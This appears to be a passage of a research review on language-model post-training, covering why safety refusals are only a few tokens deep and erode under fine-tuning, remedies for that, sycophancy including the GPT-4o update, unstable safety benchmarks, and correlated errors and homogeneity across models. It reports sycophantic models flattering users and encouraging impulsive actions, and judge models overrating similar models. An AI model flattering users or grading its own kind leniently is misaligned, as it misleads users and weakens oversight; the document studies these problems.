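*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible explanation. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model began 96.1 percent of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the same requests. When the team made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot", that figure fell to 2.1 percent. The base model had learned in pretraining that text beginning with an apology rarely goes on to give instructions.

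Safety training can therefore take a shortcut by changing only how answers begin. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a prompt $x$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose the base model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.5. If training lowers this to 0.001 but leaves the model as likely as before to finish the answer once it has begun, the whole answer becomes 500 times less likely. To see whether real models behave like this, the team compared the probabilities that chat models and their base models gave to each token of harmful answers. The probabilities differed much more over the first few tokens than later on.

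The usual training stages give a model little reason to learn to refuse beyond its opening tokens. People who write SFT examples don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it can't learn from the reward how to recover from one. New fine-tuning examples that answer directly also train the model away from refusing in its opening tokens, where refusals are concentrated. That probably helps explain why harmless data can weaken safety training so much.

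Later work supports the idea that models retain more information about harm than they use. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal state separates a harmful answer from harmless text more clearly as the answer gets longer. This signal is strongest at the tokens that open the assistant's turn, so the method inserts those tokens partway through an answer to read it.

Shallow refusals are only one proposed reason that further training weakens safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews work by other researchers, who have found that safety depends on a small share of the weights, or that the damage depends on how similar the new data is to the safety data. Another explanation is that the model behaves safely only within a limited region around its current weights, and further training moves it out of that region. Several of these explanations could be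 true at once.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to mix refusals into the fine-tuning data. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset, adding 250 safety examples lowered its harmfulness rate from 31.8 to 21.8 percent. The rate was 19.7 percent with 500 examples and 22.1 percent with 1,000, so adding more brought little further benefit. The model was still less safe than before fine-tuning. The team thought this was because the original model had been trained with RLHF, while the added examples were used only for SFT.

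Repairing a model afterward may also leave some of the damage. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example of an image-reading model that became misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow dataset. After further training on harmless data, the misalignment score of its response to one picture fell from 95 to 55, but the response was still judgmental and stereotyped. This single example is weak evidence of how well such repairs usually work.

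Another approach is to train the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi et al. (2024) trained Llama 2's chat model on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training cases the answer was a refusal from the start, and in the rest it began with up to 100 tokens of harmful content before switching to a refusal. The training data also included ordinary Alpaca instructions with the original model's own answers, to limit changes to its normal behavior. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model went on to produce harmful content 57.0 percent of the time, and the retrained model 4.5 percent. The retrained model also lost less safety when it was later fine-tuned on harmless data. Its AlpacaEval win rate fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

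*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect from preference tuning in stages. Its method suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO in each of three models. The difference lasted well beyond the opening of the response, with average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 rising from 3.3 under standard DPO to 9.0 under the staged method. This suggests that shallow refusals result from how developers have usually trained models, and that preference tuning can avoid them.

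A person who fine-tunes someone else's model can also protect the opening tokens directly. Qi and colleagues replaced the SFT loss with

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\left( \beta_t \log \frac{P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \right)$$

where $P_0$ is the safe model before fine-tuning. It resembles the DPO loss with only a chosen answer, applied to each token separately. At the start, every token has the same influence as in ordinary SFT. As a token becomes more probable than it was under $P_0$, its influence shrinks, and a larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster. The team set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token has become 2.7 times as probable as before, its influence falls to 24 percent of the original if $\beta_t$ is 2, but only to 95 percent if it is 0.1. The model can therefore learn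 the new task mostly in the later part of the answer.

The next table compares this loss with ordinary SFT on three harmless tasks, again for the Llama 2 chat model. Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 1.5 percent of the test requests.

| Task | Harmful answers, ordinary SFT (%) | Harmful answers, protected (%) | Task score, ordinary SFT | Task score, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
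| Summarizing conversations | 23.4 | 3.2 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.3 | 2.0 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The protection lowered scores only slightly on the first two tasks, but it lowered the mathematics score by more than four points, even though training on mathematics had done little harm to safety. Google's Gemma model hardly needed the protection, since ordinary SFT on the same tasks raised its harmful answers only from 1.8 percent to between 2.0 and 2.9 percent. A developer therefore can't assume that a loss of safety measured in one model will appear in another.

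Filtering the pretraining data aims instead to keep the model from learning certain things in the first place. In 2023 Qi and colleagues expected stricter selection to reduce the range and severity of harmful behavior but not to prevent it, since models generalize beyond their training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on such text, more than ten times as much as existing post-training safeguards withstood, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

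This makes filtering most promising for specialized knowledge that a model is unlikely to infer from other data. It would do much less against fraud or harassment, which mostly require ordinary writing skills. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so a small developer who starts from someone else's base model can't add it later. That developer can still mix in safety data or protect the opening tokens.

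### Flattery as a side effect

A model that refuses dangerous requests may still tell users what they want to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for answers that matched the user's views, gave way to the user on questions of fact or repeated the user's mistakes (summarized in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). All five showed the tendency.

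Sharma's team also studied the comparisons that developers use to train reward models, and found that an answer was more likely to be chosen if it agreed with the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

In 2025 OpenAI described in detail how an update had made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

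The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that together the changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This explanation fits Sharma's findings, since user ratings can favor agreeable answers. But it was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

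OpenAI's tests had also looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Their approval couldn't settle whether the update was sound, because its fault was that it made the model please users too much. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and trusted the positive figures. It later promised to add such tests and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when the figures were good.

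It would be natural to blame preference tuning for sycophancy in general. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this with three small models whose developers had released checkpoints from each stage. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The opinion test, from earlier work by Ethan Perez and colleagues, measures how often a model agrees with the user's stated beliefs, so 50 percent is neutral. ELEPHANT looks for answers that protect users' good opinion of themselves when they ask for advice. Higher scores mean more sycophancy:

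| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
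| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Most of the sycophancy was present by the end of SFT. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest increase after SFT, 11.7 points for Olmo 3 on opinions, came in the final reinforcement learning stage. Compared with the base models, SFT lowered all three SycEval scores and raised all the others. But base models are hard to score on such tests because many of their responses are malformed.

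Yang's team then looked for the source in the training data. They recorded how a model's internal activity differed between answers that agreed with the user and answers that didn't, and measured how strongly each dataset produced the same pattern. SFT and preference examples scored about equally on average, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT sets. Datasets built around imaginary people, the method that had improved Tülu 3's instruction following, tended to score high. But so did text with words like "glad" and "fun", so the measure may partly reflect a cheerful tone.

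The study doesn't rule out preference tuning as a cause of sycophancy. In all three families, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones. Stronger models that had already gone through preference tuning also wrote much of the SFT data. If GPT-4o learned to flatter from human ratings, a small model could learn to do the same by imitating its answers, and the tests would attribute this to SFT. A small developer could therefore end up with a sycophantic model without collecting any human preferences.

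Newer models are still sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared 102 models from 17 companies, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. When people leaned toward one side of a decision, every model offered more considerations for that side than against it. On average, every model also agreed with users and flattered them. Sycophancy showed no significant trend by release date, so OpenAI's experience had not led to a clear improvement across the industry.

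### How much a safety score depends on the test

Measurements of sycophancy depend on how the test is designed. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites work in which asking "are you sure?" changed a model's answer in 46 percent of cases, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. It also cites a finding that scores change substantially when the user's view is phrased as a question rather than a statement. SycEval varies the timing and strength of the user's objections together, so their effects are hard to separate.

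In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) measured how far such choices can change a comparison between models. They tested three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Mistral and Yi families, on five benchmarks for truthfulness, bias, toxicity and unnecessary refusals. They varied the prompt wording, the randomness of the answers, the number of worked examples and the scoring method, using only settings that evaluators might reasonably choose. Four of the benchmarks had 48 combinations of settings, and the fifth had 12.

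On every benchmark, changing only the settings could reverse which of two models scored higher. For the least stable pair on TruthfulQA, the less common order appeared in 23 of the 48 combinations of settings. On XSTest, one of the six tests in Tülu 3's safety average, all six possible rankings of the three models appeared, and five remained after excluding the most random setting for generating answers. An evaluator could therefore have chosen reasonable settings to make any of the three models score highest on XSTest.

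The choice of evaluation software also affects scores. Li and colleagues ran one Qwen model through three widely used evaluation packages with nominally the same settings. Its scores differed by as much as 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ, a test of social bias. The packages used the same test names but measured different things. For TruthfulQA, one compared the probabilities of the full answers, while another compared the probabilities of the letters A to D.

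Li's team ran the three models, which were small and similar in ability, with compressed weights. A large difference between two models would probably persist across more changes of settings. The study also left out tests with disguised harmful requests, which matter most for refusals. Still, it gives good reason to distrust small differences between safety scores from different developers. Ai2 tested every stage of Tülu 3 with the same published tools, so the drop after SFT is much better evidence than a comparison between its 86.7 and another developer's reported score.

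### Cheap safety training and shared gaps

In 2023 Hugging Face left safety out of Zephyr, partly because suitable data was hard to produce. A year later, anyone could download Tülu 3's safety prompts and answers and add them to an SFT run. The full run for the 8-billion-parameter model would cost less than $400 at Ai2's later price, and the safety data makes up about an eighth of it. This is a large benefit to small developers, who would often do no safety training otherwise.

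The same convenience can spread omissions. GPT-4o wrote many of Tülu 3's answers, so a model trained on them will probably pick up some of its judgments about what to refuse, including bad ones. The tests are also closely related to the training data, since WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix each have a counterpart among the six tests and the WildGuard classifier grades the refusals. Ai2 removed the training examples that overlapped with the tests, but a developer who uses both the data and the tests could still miss a kind of harm that neither covers. Errors in shared training code, such as the one in DeepSpeed, could add to these gaps.

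Public data lets outsiders look for such gaps. A researcher can count how many of Tülu 3's prompts concern fraud or malware and add more. When Qi's team found the same weak categories in OpenAI's and Meta's models, nobody outside those companies could check the training data this way. But researchers would not detect subliminal learning by reading the data.

Models trained on the same safety data won't necessarily fail on the same prompts, as Chang and colleagues found with jailbreaks. If a popular dataset leaves out a kind of harm, models trained on it are therefore more likely to share a weakness to that kind of harm than to any particular wording of a request.

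## Do models trained alike give the same answers and make the same mistakes?

Suppose three AI models check the same software and each misses 10 percent of the faults. Together they miss 0.1 percent if their mistakes are independent, but 10 percent if they all miss the same faults, in which case the second and third models add nothing. Their mistakes may also overlap partially. If the second model misses half of the faults that the first missed, and the third misses half of those that both missed, 2.5 percent get through, which is 25 times the rate for independent mistakes.

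Accuracy scores don't reveal overlap in models' mistakes, since three models that each catch 90 percent of cases score the same whether they miss the same cases or different ones. A gap in a popular safety dataset, a shared base model or a shared teacher model could cause this overlap. Researchers have found a good deal of overlap between models from different developers, but they disagree about how much of it is surprising and where it comes from.

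### Monoculture and shared components

Farmers who all plant the same variety of a crop can lose everything to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) applies this idea to decisions made with algorithms. In its model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants, and each can use its own judgment or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. Either firm alone may do better with the algorithm. But if both use it, the firm that chooses second works from the same ranking, including its mistakes. Its own judgment might have found a good applicant whom the algorithm underrated. The two hires can then be worse on average than if both firms had used their own judgment, even without an unexpected shock like a crop disease.

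*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper bound on the welfare loss from monoculture in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Still, a small average loss can fall heavily on the few people every firm turns away.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied that harm directly in *Picking on the Same Person*. They divided the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent. For the three software checkers, this ratio would be 1 with independent mistakes and 100 with identical ones. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that systems built from the same parts, such as a dataset or a base model, produce more uniform outcomes. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more uniform. Sharing a base model had mixed effects,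 depending on how the model was adapted to each task.

### The same wrong answers

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. They used published results from two leaderboards:

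| | Hugging Face | HELM (Stanford) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both were wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |

The rate of agreement expected by chance is lower on Hugging Face's leaderboard because most of its questions have ten options, while HELM's have four. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim's team knew of no public connection between the two.

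A regression estimated how each factor affected two models' agreement on errors, with the other factors held fixed. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. On HELM, where the architectures are often secret, sharing a company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more on HELM. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their expected agreement rose by 13.5 points there, compared with 5 points on Hugging Face's leaderboard.

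This makes it hard to get both accuracy and variety, because the best models from different companies are also the most likely to share mistakes. The regression doesn't identify the cause. More accurate models also tend to be newer and trained on more data, and the questions they still get wrong are unusual. Some have one very tempting wrong option, and a few may have a mistake in the answer key, in which case several good models would be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

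Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its language model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were probably poor matches for the job, so shared mistakes can't explain the whole gap. Still, applying to more firms helped much less than it would have if the firms had judged independently.

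### When one model grades another

Models also share mistakes with the models that grade them. Suppose a judge would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. A weaker model gets 60 right, all among the judge's 80, so both get the other 20 wrong. If they give the same wrong answer to 12 of those 20, the judge marks all 12 correct and the weaker model scores 72. A stronger model gets 90 right, including the judge's 80. It loses credit for the 10 that only it got right and gains perhaps 6 for shared mistakes, so it scores 86. The measured gap between the two models is 14 points, while the real gap is 30.

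Kim's team found this pattern on HELM when they used the best model from each company as a judge. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated models that were more accurate.

Picking a judge from another company may not be enough. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that can be applied to any two models:

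$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities they give each option and averaged over the questions. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree if they answered independently and spread their wrong answers evenly. Two models that are each right 80 percent of the time on four-option questions would both be right 64 percent of the time and pick the same wrong option 1.3 percent of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 65.3 percent. If they actually agree 80 percent of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.147 / 0.347, or 0.42. A $\kappa$ of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 means complete agreement.

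Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for the graded model's accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct on 71 percent of questions and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B correct on 67 percent. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama scored 51 percent and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent.

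Similarity also limits what one model can learn from another. In 180 training runs, Goel's team fine-tuned stronger models on labels from weaker ones. The stronger models gained more on tasks where the two differed more, probably because the weaker model's labels then contained information that the stronger model lacked. So if a developer uses one model to write training answers, grade them and test the result, the trained model may learn less from the answers, and shared mistakes may pass the grading. Goel's team also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, which agrees with Kim's results on accuracy.

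### How much agreement to expect

All of these results depend on a baseline, an assumption about how often unrelated models would agree. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy questions, which every model gets right 90 percent of the time, and hard ones, which every model gets right 10 percent of the time. Two models will be both right or both wrong on 82 percent of the questions (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1), even if nothing connects them except the questions. A baseline that uses only overall accuracy, which is 50 percent for each model, would predict 50 percent.

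Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, added question difficulty to the baseline and reanalyzed the same leaderboards. Nikhil Garg had worked on Kim's study, and Manish Raghavan on the original theory of algorithmic monoculture. They used a formula from educational testing, in which the probability that model $j$ handles item $i$ correctly is

$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \Phi(a_i \theta_j + d_i)$$

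where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is higher for easier items, $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and $\Phi$ turns the total into a probability. Each answer option counts as an item, so a tempting wrong option is a hard item. With difficulty included, most of the excess agreement on HELM disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

This doesn't settle the matter, because Jo's team had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' answers. If a group of nearly identical models all miss a question, the question is rated as hard and their agreement seems normal. OpenAI's models appeared almost unrelated when the team analyzed them alone, but their similarity showed again when models from other companies were added. HELM has mostly closed models from large companies, so it may lack the variety needed to detect monoculture. The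 evidence is clearer on Hugging Face's leaderboard, where models grouped by developer and family rather than by their strengths in particular subjects.

The team also proved that a baseline with enough hidden factors can account for any pattern of agreement, so calculation alone cannot choose the right baseline. Someone has to decide what to count as ordinary. The reason for the overlap hardly matters to someone using three models to catch faults, because a fault too subtle for all three gets through either way. The baseline does matter for deciding whether shared training caused the overlap, and so whether a model trained differently would help.

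Models also make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate the probability of 568 events with known outcomes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But each error was the forecast minus the outcome, so the errors can correlate simply because the outcomes were the same for every model. For example, if one forecaster always answered 30 percent and another always answered 40 percent, their errors would be perfectly correlated. Better evidence of a common bias is that all three models tended to overestimate the chance that something would happen. Judging how unusual 0.77 is would require individual human forecasts on the same questions.

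### The Artificial Hivemind

Many requests to a chatbot have no wrong answer, so researchers have to compare the responses with one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as requests for a motto or a product description. For 100 of these requests, they sampled 50 responses from each of more than 70 models, and they reported 25 of the models in detail. They turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

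The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Responses from a single model were even more similar to each other, with an average above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Some of the overlap was word for word, such as the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our", which DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used in a description of phone cases. In the best-known example, models asked for a metaphor about time mostly compared it to a river or, less often, a weaver.

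Jiang's team called these patterns an Artificial Hivemind and warned that they could make human thought more uniform. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reexamined the evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, partly using responses that Jiang's team had shared. Their main objection was that the original paper used pairs of responses to unrelated requests as its baseline, which had a typical similarity of about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be much more similar than that, because they share a topic and usually a format.

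Schaeffer's team instead measured the similarity between responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified these pairs by grouping the embeddings and, separately, by having a language model label the main idea of each response. The typical similarity was 0.72 with the first method and 0.70 with the second. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the threshold that the original paper had used as a sign of convergence. In one of Jiang's experiments, 61.2 percent of all same-request pairs had exceeded it. That share is 1.9 to 3.1 times the share among pairs with different ideas, so the effect is smaller with this comparison but still present.

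The metaphor example also differed from its description. In the shared data, 90.2 percent of responses about time mentioned a river and only 3.3 percent used weaving. The responses had one dominant idea and many rare ones, which is arguably more uniform than two groups would be. Time was also an unusually favorable example, since it was among the least varied of the 12 subjects Schaeffer's team tested.

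A larger gap is that neither team measured how varied people's answers are. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models may repeat the comparison because people do. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human responses in a small pilot but suspected that most submissions came from language models, so it left them out.

The two teams also disagreed about remedies. Jiang's team had tried a different method of sampling words, found that it helped little, and concluded that developers needed to change how they train models. Schaeffer's team pointed out that no one had shown that this sampling method increases variety, and tested changes to the prompt instead. Asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, for example, made the embeddings more varied. Under the strongest prompts, the most common idea fell from 48 percent of classifiable responses to about 35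 percent. However, the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and about twice as many responses were hard to classify. Prompting seems to make the most common idea less frequent more than it adds new ones. The team did not assess the quality of the responses.

The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* makes more cautious claims. It describes the two groups of metaphors as "visually prominent regions" in a flattened plot, and says the comparison with unrelated requests is "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence". It presents training as part of the solution, alongside changes to how models generate text. It still calls the effect pronounced, and leaves the cause to future research.

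### Counting answers and comparing them with people's

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests for a single word, such as "Name a tree", up to eight times each. Counting exact matches avoided arguments about embeddings. "Oak" made up 95 percent of the answers for trees, and "hammer" 95 percent for tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer took at least 80 percent. Asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 percent of the time.

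Parikh also compared the models' answers with those from studies in which people name members of a category. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that both covered. This is the best available reply to Schaeffer's objection, because it suggests that models do more than repeat human habits. However, the comparison covers only very short answers, such as the name of a tree, and may not hold for longer writing, such as stories.

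Results for longer responses are more mixed. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models on 25 measures, including vocabulary, layout and sentence-by-sentence content. They also asked people to rate 90 pairs of responses for similarity in meaning and form. The meaning ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with embedding similarity and 0.61 with the sentence-by-sentence measure. Embedding similarity had no significant relationship with the form ratings.

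The choice of measure can reverse a trend. Qiu's team followed five families of open-weight models from 2024 to 2026. The families moved 10 percent closer together when compared by embeddings but 9.6 percent further apart when compared by sentence content, and their response endings diverged much more. On most measures, each model's own responses became more alike, so asking one model for ten ideas may produce less variety than asking ten models for one idea each. The families' model sizes and designs also changed over those years, so the trends can't be attributed to any single part of training.

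### Web text, AI-written text and accuracy

The most obvious cause of similar answers is that developers train on much the same web pages. If so, base models should already favor the same ideas. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this by giving three base models the opening of a helpful reply ("Sure! Happy to help.") followed by the start of a metaphor. These were the most common comparisons in 100 attempts per subject:

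| Subject | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river (87%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) |
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) |
| Language | bridge (21%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) |
| Hope | light (33%) | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) |
| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) |

All three models chose the same image for doubt and language, and related images for hope. These models had no post-training, so post-training can't be the only source of such agreement. Their metaphors varied more without the helpful opening, so the shared preferences were present but needed the right prompt to bring them out.

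Simple word frequency doesn't explain the models' preferences. Parikh found that the models' favorite answer was the one most common in ordinary text in only 14 of 96 categories. If models had picked answers in proportion to their frequency in ordinary text, the favorites would have made up an average of 12 percent of answers, rather than the actual 63 percent.

The base-model test also doesn't separate human writing from text written by AI. Recent pretraining data contains both, and an opening like "Sure! Happy to help." may lead a base model to imitate chatbot transcripts. Developers also fine-tune on outputs from the same few models, which could directly spread a recurring phrase or a mistake. Jiang's team lists AI-written data as a possible reason for the similarity between companies' models, but none of these studies tests its effect separately. A direct test would train copies of one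 base model on the same prompts, with answers from one model, several models or people, and compare the results.

Models also agree more as they become more accurate. Strong models no longer make the scattered mistakes of weak ones, and they tend to get the remaining difficult or ambiguous questions wrong in the same way. This would happen to some extent even if developers shared nothing. But accuracy can't explain why models choose the same tree or metaphor when no answer is more accurate than another.

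### What post-training adds

One way to look for the effect of post-training is to compare a base model with its post-trained version, since both share the same pretraining. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) did this for several model families and found that the base model predicted people's behavior better in almost every case, though the differences were small on average. The study compared models with people rather than with each other, so it doesn't show whether post-training makes models more alike.

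Base models are also hard to compare, because they often need worked examples before they will answer a question at all, and the examples influence the answer. Qiu's team therefore treated base models only as a rough reference and compared the later checkpoints, which can all answer the same prompt. They compared the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 recipes, which start from different base models but apply SFT, DPO and RLVR in the same order. The embedding distance between the two fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. Sentence content and wording also became more similar, but the use of headings and the opening and closing phrases diverged.

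Parikh found that SFT was the largest step toward the common one-word answers in three open pipelines, and that later stages changed little. Qiu's finding that DPO brought the models closer need not contradict this, because Qiu's team did not directly compare the base models with SFT, and the two studies measured different things. A model's one-word answer can become "oak" during SFT, and the way it writes paragraphs can still change during DPO. Fortier and colleagues, who studied how much each model repeats itself, also found strong repetition after SFT and only modest increases later.

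Fortier's team then edited the fine-tuning data to find out whether SFT creates favorite answers or strengthens existing ones. They trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the test subjects. Favorites still emerged, such as the river for time. Adding one example that used a subject's existing favorite raised that favorite's share to between 48 and 92 percent. One example of a metaphor outside the model's usual range, such as time as a sandwich, had no visible effect, but five to seven copies were enough to teach it. SFT can therefore introduce a new favorite if the data repeats it. Commercial datasets are far larger than this one and may repeat some ideas many times.

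Versions of the same base model can also differ in their most common answer. When Fortier's team compared Llama 3.1's base version, their own fine-tuned version and Meta's assistant, the most common metaphor sometimes differed. Pretraining seems to determine which answers are likely, and post-training then affects which one is most common and by how much.

To isolate the recipe's effect fully, researchers would have to apply at least two recipes to at least two base models. If models with the same recipe and different bases were closer than models with different recipes and the same base, the recipe would be the stronger influence. The published comparisons cover only parts of this design. Tülu 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model but not a recipe. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 have related recipes, but their data differs. Qiu's team also did not follow a pair with unrelated recipes, so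 the distances between Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 might have fallen just as much if the two models had come from competing companies.

### When a second training run helps

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when models trained on the same dataset can have different weaknesses. Some mistakes come from random choices made during training, so another run with a new seed may avoid them. Under certain conditions, the chance that every run makes the same mistake falls exponentially with the number of runs. But every run repeats the mistakes that come from the data.

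Suppose a group makes up one in 1,000 of the people a system will evaluate, and the system is trained on 1,000 randomly chosen examples. The chance that the examples include nobody from the group is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. With 5,000 examples, the chance falls to 0.7 percent. If the examples include nobody from the group, retraining on them with new random seeds can't teach the system about the group.

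A second safety-training run might therefore produce a model that resists some of the jailbreaks that work on the first, as Chang and colleagues' reruns suggest. But it would not make up for a gap in the refusal data. To do that, the developer needs new examples or a model that someone else trained on different ones.
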